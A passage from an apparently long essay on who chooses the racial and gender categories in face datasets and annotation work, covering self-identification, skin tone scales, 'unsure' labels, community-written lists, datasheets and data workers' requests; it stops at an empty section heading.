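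Microsoft, by contrast, sold gender classification. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw software for inferring gender, age and emotion from faces, and it gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that the company was acknowledging some of the criticism activists and academics had made for years.

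It is harder to tell which criticism led Microsoft to withdraw gender classification. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* lists gender among the withdrawn attributes, along with smiles, hair and makeup, but gives specific reasons only for emotion, such as privacy and a lack of consensus. The company had known since 2018 about the 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women, but that doesn't show that *Gender Shades* caused the withdrawal. According to Fortune (2022), Microsoft also kept the technology for some purposes, including Seeing AI, an app that describes objects to people with visual impairments. A blind person may reasonably want to know what a sighted person would notice about a stranger, so a label that is objectionable in other products can be useful in this one.

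Evidence of bias has changed other products. Narayanan mentions that Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding gender bias, and that British police altered a risk assessment tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such changes, but thinks there have been few of them.

These cases count against the view that research on bias only helps companies refine the products they already sell. But they don't show that anyone outside the companies gained power over the categories, because Google and Microsoft each decided alone to withdraw the gender labels and could restore them the same way.

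### Three kinds of harm

Part of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from treating different harms as one. Suppose a city's cameras assign one of seven ethnicities to everyone who walks past, and the software labels many Indian residents Latino. The city then underestimates how many Indian people use a clinic and doesn't hire a Hindi interpreter. Misclassification causes this harm, and more accurate software would reduce it.

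If the police use face recognition software to follow members of one minority around a city, making the software more accurate makes the harm worse. Nobody could discover this harm by examining the dataset, because it depends on what the police do. *Gender Shades* cites an investigation of 100 American police departments that found African Americans were more likely than other people to be stopped and to be subjects of face recognition searches. Evidence of this kind comes from police records and interviews.

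The third harm is naturalisation. After ten years of reports that use the same seven ethnicities, city officials may come to think of these as the groups that live there. A Samoan community could then find it hard to convince anyone that it exists, even if no official wishes it harm. Miceli and colleagues see this risk even in careful documentation, because merely listing a dataset's racial categories may make them look more natural.

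The evidence is much stronger for misclassification than for naturalisation. Researchers have measured error rates on many thousands of faces. The evidence for naturalisation comes from fieldwork with annotators, who may well have believed in the categories beforehand. There is little evidence of how a classifier's results affect the people who read them. To help test this, researchers could give two groups of people reports about the same city, one with four ethnicities and one with twelve, and ask them a month later to describe the city's population in their own words. If the categories had become natural to the readers, the two groups should describe the population differently.

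Remedies for one harm can cause problems elsewhere. Dropping ethnicity from the city's software would prevent the first two harms from that system, but the city would lose a way to check whether its services reach everyone. And people who complain about a category may not want a neutral replacement. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 people in technology, including a woman of colour who worked on a virtual reality product that gave every user white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and was told that nobody had asked for it. The company then made the hands grey, which she also disliked and called colour-blind.

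### Can anyone test a claim about power?

Some claims about power are too broad to test. Miceli and colleagues write that machine learning will "inevitably perpetuate injustices" if powerful organisations with their own agendas stay in control. When Microsoft withdrew its gender classifier, a critic could say that it was protecting its reputation and keeping control of the decision. If Microsoft had kept the classifier, that would also have fitted the claim. Neither outcome is evidence for the claim unless critics say in advance what a company could do to prove it wrong.

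Narayanan, who is sympathetic to structural criticism, sees the same difficulty in testing the popular claim that small improvements delay deeper reform, because nobody can observe the reform that would otherwise have happened. Hiring software provides some indirect support for the claim. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. Journalists tested one tool that scores applicants on video and found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they added a bookshelf to the background.

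Narrower claims about power can be proved wrong. The researchers in Sofia and Buenos Aires could have found that annotators regularly overruled the client, but they found that the client had the final say. Miceli and colleagues would answer a demand for predictions in roughly this way. They hold that quantitative measures alone can't explain how people produce data, and they call for more interviews and observation. Those methods seem right for learning how someone reached a decision, but measuring how much the decision changed a trained model takes an experiment that varies the list of categories.

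Their argument also implies a prediction that researchers could test without interviews. If requesters choose categories to suit their customers, the same requester should use different lists of races for an American advertiser and a Brazilian one, even when the faces come from the same collection. If it uses the same list for both, habit or convenience is a better explanation.

*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, which probably comes from the work of Barabas and colleagues, describes a way of studying up with a statistical model that predicts the behaviour of judges instead of defendants. The researchers used court records and details about the judges, such as age, marital status and education, to predict which bail decisions would leave someone in jail for more than 48 hours. Given one decision that led to such a detention and one that didn't, the model ranked the first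 as riskier 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They report 66.4% on the same measure for a widely used tool that assesses defendants. The comparison doesn't mean much, because the two models predict different things, and long detentions may be easier to predict than missed court dates.

The researchers classed every detention of more than 48 hours on unaffordable bail under the outcome "Failure to Adhere" to the US Constitution. Many judges would dispute that definition. So in studying power, the researchers, like requesters, chose a contestable label and treated it as the ground truth. The difference is that they published the definition, so a judge can argue with it. They also report that their original study stopped because the state considered it too politically risky to let its own data raise questions about judges. We have only their account of this, but it illustrates a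 practical obstacle to studying up, which is that the people under study often control the records.

### Numbers in the service of questions about power

Widder's interviews suggest one reason bias research gets more attention inside companies. Engineers tended to respect ethical concerns backed by measurements and to dismiss those based on personal experience. One engineer disliked filling in model cards, short documents about a model's uses and limits, because another person might answer the questions differently. The engineer's team was automating the answers to make them objective. Requesters who discard annotators' minority labels treat disagreement in much the same way. Widder describes *Gender Shades* as crucial and doesn't want researchers to give up measurement, but thinks technical work should be open about what it can't establish so that other kinds of knowledge also count.

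Narayanan argues that research on fairness metrics has focused on a small part of the harm that automated decisions cause, and that the structural critics who followed have engaged too little with technical detail. This limits the critics to important but blunt questions, such as whether a system should exist. Narayanan proposes a "third wave" that would still use quantitative methods but would study the whole institution, including the people who apply an algorithm's results.

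Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, for example, surveyed people by asking them to choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. This result is quantitative, but it challenges pretrial detention itself. Narayanan writes about decisions such as bail and hiring, and the approach may be harder to apply to a face dataset that thousands of developers use for different purposes.

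*Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) combines the two approaches on a smaller scale. The researchers trained models to find gender bias in text, then discussed the results with people who work in galleries, libraries, archives and museums. They call their models "sandcastles", a digital humanities term for something people build in order to talk about it. They wanted to learn which kinds of gender bias a model can and can't identify, and to draw attention to unequal power between genders. Even the model's mistakes can be useful for that purpose, because an archivist who disagrees with it has to explain what they would count as bias.

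## Who else could set the categories?

If requesters shouldn't choose racial categories alone, either someone else has to choose them or researchers have to manage without any, which is hard. COMPAS, the reoffending program that gave more false alarms for Black defendants, didn't use race, so the ProPublica journalists who tested it in 2016 needed a separate record of each defendant's race. They took it from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which used Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Perhaps the best-known dispute about fairness in machine learning therefore depends on that office's racial labels. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, by Hanna and colleagues, reports that Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, later told them he didn't know how the county had classified people.

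*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes the general problem as a dilemma. A system that ignores race still learns from a society in which race has affected where people live and what they earn, so it will probably repeat those inequalities. But a system that uses race treats a category that people created to rank one another as if it were a property of each person. American civil rights law faced the same problem. Officials kept counting people in the categories that earlier laws had used to exclude them, partly to enforce the new laws.

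Facebook inferred an "ethnic affinity" from users' activity and let advertisers target people by it. ProPublica found that advertisers could use this to keep Black, Asian and Hispanic people from seeing housing adverts. Facebook withdrew the feature, but researchers then found that advertisers could still discriminate without it.

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, add that whoever holds the data can also decide what counts as unfair. Insurers, for example, argued that each customer should pay for their own risk, which let them charge some groups more and call it fair. A better list of groups might not help much if the same company still decided how to compare them. A review of any alternative should therefore cover who writes the options, who assigns them to people, what a model can then output, and how much it costs.

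### Groups without racial names

Benthall and Haynes want to replace racial categories with groups that an algorithm finds in patterns of segregation. A common measure of segregation between the Black and White residents of a city is

$$D = \frac{|p_1 - q_1| + |p_2 - q_2| + \dots + |p_n - q_n|}{2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the city's White residents who live in the first district, $q_1$ is the share of its Black residents who live there, and so on for all $n$ districts. $D$ is 0 if the two groups are spread over the districts in the same proportions, and 1 if no district has residents from both groups. Calculating $D$ requires first sorting the residents by race.

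Their method starts from facts that influence how people classify one another, such as skin colour, class and national origin. The developer adds up these facts for each district and uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination that varies most between districts. The developer then scores each resident on that combination, uses a cut-off to divide the residents into two groups, and can check whether a model treats the two groups alike.

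Suppose a city has four districts of equal size, with these shares of residents:

| District | Dark skin | Low income | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| East | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| South | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| West | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Birthplace gets no weight, because it doesn't differ between the districts. Skin colour and income get equal weight, so in effect a resident scores one point for dark skin and one for a low income. If the cut-off is two points, a well-paid Black lawyer falls into the same group as a well-paid White one. If a bank then refused the Black lawyer a loan because of race, a comparison between the groups wouldn't show it, because both lawyers are in the same group. If the cut-off is one point, the Black lawyer is grouped with poor White residents, among others. The developer still sets the categories by choosing the facts and the cut-off.

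The method has one clear advantage over the Sofia list because it doesn't require anyone to apply American categories in Bulgaria. Benthall and Haynes hadn't implemented or tested it, and they acknowledge that the groups might not match anything people recognise as race. They would count some mismatches as discoveries because these could reveal discrimination that no law yet covers.

Hanna and colleagues agree with their diagnosis but reject their remedy. They argue that people sort one another by race whether or not an algorithm does, so removing the word sidesteps the problem. Groups based on housing may also be of little use for studying courts or employers. And people would probably interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry. The lawyer's case supports the first objection, because the bank acted on his race, not on a score.

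### Several measures of race

Hanna and colleagues would keep race but stop treating it as one variable. They match each way of measuring it to the questions it can help answer. The category a person ticks on a form may be suitable for studying disease rates. An onlooker's first impression is more relevant to racial profiling in the street. A landlord may hear an applicant's accent or read a surname, so a study of housing discrimination needs impressions that people form after some contact.

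Hanna and colleagues cite Howell and Emerson, who compared five ways of measuring race in the United States and found that each gave a different picture of inequality. A version with five self-identified groups explained the most variation in income, housing and health. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to collect more than one measure where possible. If a man calls himself Latino but looks Middle Eastern to most onlookers, an auditor with both labels could study how software treats people who look like him without losing his own description.

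A requester can use this advice to choose which kind of label to collect, though collecting several kinds adds expense. The advice doesn't settle who writes the options for each kind.

Hanna and colleagues also ask whether researchers always need to sort people by race. They cite a survey of 13 American jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software had taken in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The police's conduct was evidence of a serious problem, so nobody had to classify the software's results by race to see it. This approach avoids the dilemma where records of such conduct exist, but it wouldn't reveal that a face classifier fails for Black women.

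### Asking the people in the pictures

Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways of obtaining demographic data. People can describe themselves, annotators can label them, or a model can infer the labels from other information. Self-description probably gives the most accurate labels and gives people the most control, but many decline to answer. Annotators leave fewer gaps but make more mistakes, and they cost too much for very large datasets. Inference is the most likely to be wrong, but companies use it widely because they can start with data they already have.

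Sony AI chose the first approach for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset for testing computer vision models. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people pictured agreed to this use, received payment, and can later withdraw their pictures without returning the money. Scheuerman, who led the audit of 92 face databases, is a co-author.

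The form asks for pronouns and ancestry instead of gender and race. The team chose pronouns because people tend to use them in public, whereas gender identity can be sensitive, and chose ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. According to the paper's supplement, people could choose one or more of "she", "he", "they" and "ze", or answer "none of the above" or "prefer not to say". For ancestry, they had to choose at least one of five world regions and could add any of 22 subregions, which the team took from the United Nations. A Samoan, who had no category in Sofia or in FairFace, could choose Polynesia, and a Syrian could choose Western Asia.

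But Sony's researchers still decided what people could say about themselves. People could write in an eye colour, hair colour or nationality that wasn't on the form, but the supplement lists no write-in answer for pronouns or ancestry. The form's nationalities come from a British government list, so they include *Cymro* and *Cymraes*, the Welsh words for a Welshman and a Welshwoman, but not "Kurdish", which a Kurd would have to write in.

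In 1960 the US census began to let residents identify their own race, which interviewers had previously decided, but residents still didn't set the options. According to Hanna and colleagues, a federal directive of 1977 set five standard groups, one of which combined Asians and Pacific Islanders, and these groups spread to companies and schools. A Samoan who filled in a form based on the directive could identify herself only as part of a group that also included Koreans, until the government separated Asians from Pacific Islanders in 1997 and let people choose more than one race.

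Ancestry is also a poor substitute for race in some studies. An Egyptian and a Nigerian could both choose Africa as their ancestry, although strangers in many countries would treat them differently. That may be one reason Xiang and colleagues found larger gaps in model performance when they grouped people by both skin tone and ancestry than by either alone. Some of the increase may be due to chance, though, because dividing people into more, smaller groups tends to widen the gap between the best and worst results.

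Self-reports still let the team find faults that a caption or an onlooker's guess could have hidden. Given a set of gender-related descriptions, CLIP chose a gender-neutral one 69% of the time for people who use "he" and 38% for people who use "she". The team also found that software that checks whether two photographs show the same person was less accurate for people who use "she", and traced this to their more varied hairstyles. Without the pronouns, nobody would have looked for that cause, which a developer could work on without collecting more pictures of women.

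Testing a model on FHIBE doesn't change the categories it can output, so a gender classifier with two outputs will still have two afterwards. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that developers may not train models on the dataset, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. They also report that all the materials were in English and that participants had to pass a short English test, so many people had no chance to describe themselves.

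Asking people to categorise themselves was expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and kept about a third of them, or roughly $30 for each one it kept. Fixed costs of about $450,000, for legal services, quality checks and a data platform, raise that to about $74. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers also worked on the project at least part-time. At $30 each, a dataset as large as FairFace would cost more than $3 million. Sony's spending also covered consent, worldwide recruitment and detailed labels for things such as pose and clothing, not just self-identification.

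Cheaper methods therefore remain in use. One person judged everyone's ethnicity and sex for the 2026 dataset by Moussi and colleagues, who acknowledge this as a limitation.

### Skin tone and facial measurements

Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark by skin tone, partly because racial labels are unstable. Using skin tone also seems to avoid the need to ask people about themselves. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists created to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light. The dermatologists considered a patient's hair, eyes and history of sunburn as well as skin. They began with four types and later added the two darkest to include more people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Annotators can't tell from a portrait whether a member of parliament burns in the sun, so they can apply only part of the original test. Hanna and colleagues also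 point out that Buolamwini and Gebru didn't rethink gender in the same way.

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* tests a newer, ten-shade scale created by Ellis Monk of Harvard. An older chart has 36 shades, which may be too many for annotators to tell apart. Monk and researchers at Google photographed 19 people in varied lighting, choosing people of different ethnicities to help annotators separate skin tone from race. One of the researchers labelled each picture, and Monk made the final decision. The team then judged other annotators mainly by whether their median answer was within one shade of Monk's. This is a sensible way to teach a scale, since Monk knows what each shade stands for, but it also means that he both defined the categories and had the final say on how the pictures were labelled.

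The team's choice of experts affected what it measured. In a pilot, dermatologists tended to estimate the colour of the skin under a person's clothes, as they might for a patient. The team wanted to know how a person looks to others, so it hired photographers instead, five in India and five in the United States. The two groups differed significantly on three pictures, and for two of these the photographers in India tended to choose lighter shades. This is weak evidence of a regional difference, because with dozens of pictures and a 5% threshold, one or two differences could easily arise by chance. The researchers found better evidence of regional differences among a larger pool of crowdworkers in five regions. They recommend hiring varied annotators and collecting more judgements per picture, which raises the cost.

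A model trained on these labels could output only a shade. It would never label a Samoan "Latino", but it would group together people who face different prejudices. Software can instead calculate skin colour from the pixels, without a human annotator, but the result changes with the lighting.

IBM researchers tried measuring the whole face. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they took about a million photographs from Flickr and labelled them, mostly automatically, under ten schemes. Three of the schemes use distances and other measurements based on 19 points on the head and face, according to the team's own paper, *Diversity in Faces* (2019). Others cover symmetry, contrast, skin colour and pose. The researchers also included predictions of age and gender, so they still used some ordinary categories.

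Software can easily measure a million faces, and a model could learn to output the distance between someone's eyes without naming a race. But an auditor who wants to know whether a product fails for people with wide-set eyes still has to group people by deciding where "wide" begins. More seriously, Hanna and colleagues fear that developers will try to predict people's psychology from such measurements, much as earlier scientists measured faces and skulls to rank races and judge character.

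### "Unsure" and "other"

A requester can make a smaller change by letting annotators decline to choose. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky relabelled people in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs. Earlier researchers had taken gender labels from the captions, labelling a picture male if its caption mentioned a man and dropping it if the caption mentioned both a man and a woman. Zhao and colleagues instead paid workers $10 an hour to label the people by looking at them in the pictures. Three workers labelled each person, choosing from male, female and "unsure".

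The earlier researchers had labelled 5,413 of the pictures. The new labels agreed with theirs for 66.3% and contradicted them for only 1.4%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that nobody could reliably give the other 32.3%, or about 1,750 pictures, a single gender. Their stated reasons are that the person was too small or that the picture showed several people of different genders. The 32.3% figure therefore shows how often a dataset can contain a definite gender that onlookers wouldn't have assigned, but it is weak evidence about non-binary people.

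"Unsure" became the final label for 26.6% of the 28,315 people. When workers disagreed, the person was often a child, had a partly hidden face, or didn't fit a stereotype, such as a woman with short hair. This is useful for a developer to know, but the "unsure" label affects a model only if the developer trains on it. When Zhao and colleagues compared captions by skin colour, they used only the 10,969 pictures (out of 15,762) labelled lighter or darker, so people whose skin colour was hard to judge had no influence on the comparison.

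Researchers also add "unsure" to lists that have hardly changed. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026), a study of software that works out where people are looking, used FairFace's model to suggest each person's ethnicity and gender, which one annotator then checked. The annotator could choose Caucasian, Asian, Afro-American or "Unsure" for ethnicity, but apparently had no "Unsure" option for gender. If a Samoan were labelled "Unsure", the label would record the annotator's doubt rather than the lack of a suitable category.

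The "Other" category has a different fault, which is that its members may have nothing in common except that they didn't fit the five named categories. In the Broward County data, it covered 343 defendants. A model can learn to predict "Other", but an error rate for that group wouldn't describe any particular population.

Adding a "nonbinary" option doesn't help much if annotators can't tell when to use it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* notes that annotators for *FACET* chose "nonbinary" for less than 1% of their gender labels, and attributes this mainly to the lack of clear visual signs. A classifier trained on those labels could output "nonbinary" but would seldom do so. Only the people in the pictures can reliably say that the label applies to them.

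### Keeping annotators' disagreement

Developers can also keep every annotator's answer. A model trained on individual labels can learn that 60% of annotators would call a face Caucasian, and some researchers also predict how each annotator would answer. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* describes this approach as increasingly common. If the dataset records where annotators live, a developer could ask how people in Sweden or Japan would label a face. FHIBE has nearly the records this would require. It identifies who made each annotation and gives the person's age, pronouns and ancestry if they agreed to share them.

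This stops the requester from hiding disagreement, but it requires more judgements per picture. It also doesn't change the list of categories, so if no annotator could choose "Middle Eastern", none of the predicted annotators can either. The developer also has to decide which group's predicted answer the finished product will show, which a majority vote used to settle automatically.

### Categories that communities write

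The most direct answer to a complaint about who wrote a list of categories is to have someone else write it. Andrus and Villeneuve's best example is from North America, where some Indigenous tribes have led their own data collection and rejected "blood quantum", a standard that outsiders imposed and that defines membership by the fraction of a person's ancestry. This let the tribes describe their members in their own terms. However, Hanna and colleagues note that blood quantum remains a legal requirement for membership in tribal constitutions. Where that is so, a community that writes its own list can still apply the outsiders' test and exclude people who consider themselves members.

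Tribal governments can settle such questions, but nobody has a comparable right to speak for everyone who might be called Latino or Middle Eastern. A developer who wanted community-written categories for a worldwide face dataset would have to find dozens of groups, choose their representatives, and accept lists that overlapped. A model could handle the overlap by scoring each category separately, but it would be hard to compare with models that use other lists.

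Andrus and Villeneuve suggest that a data cooperative or a data trust could hold the data. In a cooperative, people pool their data and govern it together. In a trust, an independent trustee looks after it for them. A cooperative with photographs and self-descriptions from 5,000 members, for example, could test a company's classifier and report the error rates for groups that its members had defined, without handing over anyone's details. Encryption can also protect the details, but, as Andrus and Villeneuve point out, it doesn't give people a say in how others categorise them.

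The projects that come closest to community authorship are about subjects other than race and gender. Hall (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, describes World Wide Dishes, a dataset of food and the customs around it. Community members contributed data and helped guide the research. The project depended on mediators who built trust, made it easier to take part, and explained what the communities valued. Mediators would probably find this harder with race, because people have more to fear from a record of their ethnicity than from a record of their recipes. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a study of language hostile to autistic people in which annotators had less authority. They added words to a shared glossary but couldn't change the researchers' initial definitions while they worked.

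Projects can count as participatory without giving anyone outside the team the final decision. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps such projects, requires them to have a documented way for affected people or frontline practitioners to "influence decisions" about, for example, the definition of the problem or the control of data. A requester could meet that standard by asking a community for categories and then using half of them. Even letting people choose the categories freely may not be enough if they expect the requester to judge the result, as the petrol-station team did when it invented its own vehicle categories.

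### What the requester still controls

The alternatives change different parts of the process:

| Alternative | Who writes the options | Who assigns them | What a model trained on the labels could answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups from segregation | The developer, through the facts and cut-off | An algorithm | An unnamed group | Detailed personal data |
| Self-identification | The author of the form | The person described | An option on the form | Recruitment, consent and pay |
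| Skin tone | The author of the scale | Usually onlookers | A shade | Training and repeated judgements |
| Facial measurements | Whoever chooses the measurements | Mostly software | A number | Low per picture |
| "Unsure" | The requester | Onlookers | "Unsure", if the developer keeps it | Fewer definite labels |
| Every annotator's label | The requester | Onlookers | Proportions, or one group's likely answer | More judgements |
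| Community-written list | The community's representatives | Members or people they choose | The community's categories | Long cooperation |

When people identify themselves, the requester no longer decides which category each person belongs to, but usually still decides which categories are on the list. A list written by the community can take both decisions away from the requester. The requester still decides whether to use that list, unless the community also controls something the requester needs, such as the photographs. Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that cooperatives and trusts will form unless outside pressure makes companies take the collection of demographic data seriously.

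An open-ended question lets people write their own category, but whoever groups the answers afterwards still sets the categories used to report results. Hanna and colleagues list open-ended questions as the usual way to measure racial identity. Suppose 10,000 people answer one, and some of them write "Samoan", "Polynesian", "Pacific Islander" or "Samoan and German". A developer could train a model like CLIP on those words without sorting them. But to report an error rate for each group, someone has to decide which answers belong together, because a group of three people is too small to give a reliable figure. The developer could keep the original words and send the proposed groups back to the people who wrote them, who could then object before anyone calculated a result.

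## What can documentation, worker participation and law change?

A developer doesn't have to send its proposed groups back to the people who described themselves, or even explain how it formed them. Researchers, data workers and legislators have tried to change this. Some measures expose a requester's decisions to criticism, some rule out certain decisions, and others let someone else share in making them. Exposing a decision may not change it, since a requester that publishes its reasons for listing seven ethnicities can still list the same seven next time.

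### What a datasheet records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the one manufacturers supply with an electronic component. The dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, and how others should use it. They would read the questions before collecting anything, while they could still change their plans. The paper opposes having software write the answers, because the document is partly meant to make the creators think.

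Several of the questions bear on race and gender labels. Creators who answer them state on whose behalf they made the dataset and who paid for it. If the dataset divides people into groups, they explain how they identified the groups and how many people are in each. They say who collected the data, how much those people were paid, and whether the people in the pictures consented and can withdraw consent. They also say whether they observed the information directly, got it from the people concerned, or inferred it from other information. A careful answer would tell readers whether a race label records self-identification or an observer's impression.

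The datasheet template has no question about who chose the categories, which alternatives they rejected, or who could overrule an annotator. "Each face has one of seven ethnicities, which paid annotators assigned" would be an acceptable description of the Sofia labels. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet doesn't demonstrate construct validity, meaning that the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. However, a datasheet may contain enough information to show that the labels lack construct validity.

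A datasheet therefore shows part of what a requester decided, in the requester's own words. It constrains requesters only when someone requires one. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has required datasheets for new datasets submitted to its datasets track. That requirement did not apply to the company that emailed the annotators in Sofia, because it had no paper to submit.

Inviting more people to help document a dataset doesn't necessarily give them more authority. *Power to the People?* (2022) examines Google's Data Cards Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets. The activities can prompt useful criticism, but because their main aim is a better dataset, participants get predefined roles and clear tasks. Someone asked to test whether a description of the categories is readable has no obvious opportunity to reject the categories.

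### A sample entry for the Bulgarian project

Miceli and colleagues (2020) suggest four further questions. Whose product do the annotations serve, and how? Whose reasoning is behind the categories? Who resolved disagreements? Who decided whether the labels were correct? They want clients to help answer these questions, because annotators can't document decisions that nobody explained to them. Clients should also keep the instructions they sent and record why they chose their annotation platform.

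Here is what an entry for the face-labelling project in Sofia might look like, using the published fieldwork.

| Question | Answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Whose product do the labels serve? | A local computer vision company's face recognition model for mobile phones | Why the model needed sex, age and ethnicity |
| Where did the pictures come from? | The client supplied them | Their original source, and whether the people in them knew of this use |
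| Whose reasoning is behind the categories? | The client's: its email listed two sexes, several age groups and seven ethnicities | Who wrote the list, where it came from and what it left out on purpose |
| What do the ethnicity labels record? | Three annotators' judgements from photographs | Whether the client treated them as appearance or as identity |
| Who resolved disagreements? | The client, if the company asked | Which faces the annotators found difficult, if any |
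| Who decided whether the labels were correct? | Eva, the founder, did the final check | Whether the client later changed or rejected any labels |

The client could probably fill several of these gaps in an hour. The researchers may also know more than they published, since they signed non-disclosure agreements that covered the company's clients. But if an annotator hesitated over a face and then chose "Caucasian" without telling anyone, a later inquiry is unlikely to uncover that hesitation. Requesters would have to record such doubts during the work, for instance by letting annotators mark a face as fitting no category.

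Even the incomplete entry is useful, because a developer considering the dataset would learn from it that nobody at the annotation company could confirm consent and that the list of ethnicities came with no explanation. An ordinary description of the dataset could leave out both facts, even if it gave the number of faces in each ethnic group.

Clients have reasons to refuse documentation, which takes time and may reveal trade secrets. The Spanish client that had Ali's team label its car photographs asked the researchers not to reveal its categories, which it considered a strategic advantage. Miceli and colleagues reply that good records help companies settle disputes, comply with data protection law and keep knowledge when workers leave. But a company could get all three benefits without showing the records to anyone outside.

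### What researchers report in practice

Academic researchers have fewer secrets to protect, but they still leave out a lot. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 on natural language processing, the field that develops software for handling human language.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
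|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The figure for guidelines matters most because guidelines normally contain the categories and their definitions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted guidelines as released only if another team could realistically repeat the annotation from them. For about two-thirds of the tasks, readers therefore couldn't fully check which answers the annotators were allowed to give.

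A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these details from the papers. On a smaller set that people had also coded, it agreed with the final human answers about as well as two people agreed with each other. It agreed less closely on guidelines and recruitment, so those percentages are less certain than the one for training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching for terms such as "human annotation", which may favour authors who take annotation seriously, so the true rates could be lower.

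In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting had already been improving since 2018. It rose slightly in 2022 and then improved more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate effect and suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Since there was no comparable group of papers without a checklist, we can't tell whether reporting would have stalled otherwise.

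Papers on subjects such as hate speech and bias, where an annotator's background is especially likely to matter, didn't consistently report more than the others. None of the 26 features in the study records who chose the categories. A paper could score perfectly and still leave out where its list of categories came from, which the audit of 92 face databases found missing more often than any other fact. Companies publish less than academics do, and in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues describe the decisions behind industrial image data as widely undocumented.

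### What data workers asked for

Most proposals for documenting datasets come from people who use them. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues asked the people who produce datasets about documentation. The research took two and a half years and included 33 interviews and five workshops with the two companies from the 2020 study. Some of the interviews came from the fieldwork for that earlier study. The interviewees included ten requesters, some of them clients of the two companies.

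By the workshops in late 2021, both companies had begun writing more documents, but mainly for managers and clients. In 2019 the Buenos Aires company had mostly recorded workers' performance, which it displayed on a scoreboard that everyone could see. It later built an internal wiki about its projects to help workers learn. Sole, a team leader, said the focus had since shifted back to the client: "Because right now I ask myself: who am I doing this for?" The Sofia company's new forms were in English and meant for managers to fill in. By then, workers in Syria were doing 90% of its projects, and most of these workers didn't speak English.

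In one workshop, three researchers from a Nordic university met the Syrian workers who labelled their thermal video of a harbour. The university wanted software that would raise an alarm if someone fell into the water. The researchers acted as annotators and listed what they would need to know, such as the categories, the difficult cases and how precise to be. The real annotators then added two questions the researchers had missed, about pay and the ethical implications of the data.

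Across the workshops, workers at the two companies asked for the following:

| Subject | Requests |
|---|---|
| Pay | What each worker will earn, how many people will share the budget, how difficult the task is, and a review afterwards of whether the pay matched the effort |
| Purpose | Who the client is, where the data come from and what product they will train |
| Instructions | Clear categories, difficult cases, standards for rejecting work, and a dated record of changes |
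| Influence | A way to send feedback to the client, and a part in writing the instructions |

The Syrian workers also suggested that clients promise in writing not to use personal data for harmful purposes. Such a promise would constrain a client if someone could enforce it. Most of the other requests would let workers see the client's decisions, which they usually know less about than a reader of a good datasheet would.

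Writing instructions jointly would come closest to sharing authority, but an annotator could help explain the difference between "Latino" and "Caucasian" without having any say over whether those are the right categories. The study doesn't report that anyone asked to choose racial or gender categories. That is weak evidence that they didn't want to, since the workshops discussed harbour videos and false identity cards. Someone did ask why the harbour labels left out animals, and was told that the client had no need for them. That is a good reason for a system that detects people in the water, but it would be a much worse reason to leave out a Middle Eastern category if the product had to work on Middle Eastern faces.

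Some of the requests could make workers defer more to clients. The Buenos Aires workers wanted more information about clients' expectations so they could complete tasks "according to what each client has in mind". They received a fixed salary whatever the project, but the company evaluated their performance against those expectations. So a fixed salary may not be enough to get annotators to speak up about a category if their reviews depend on pleasing the client.

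### What stood in the way

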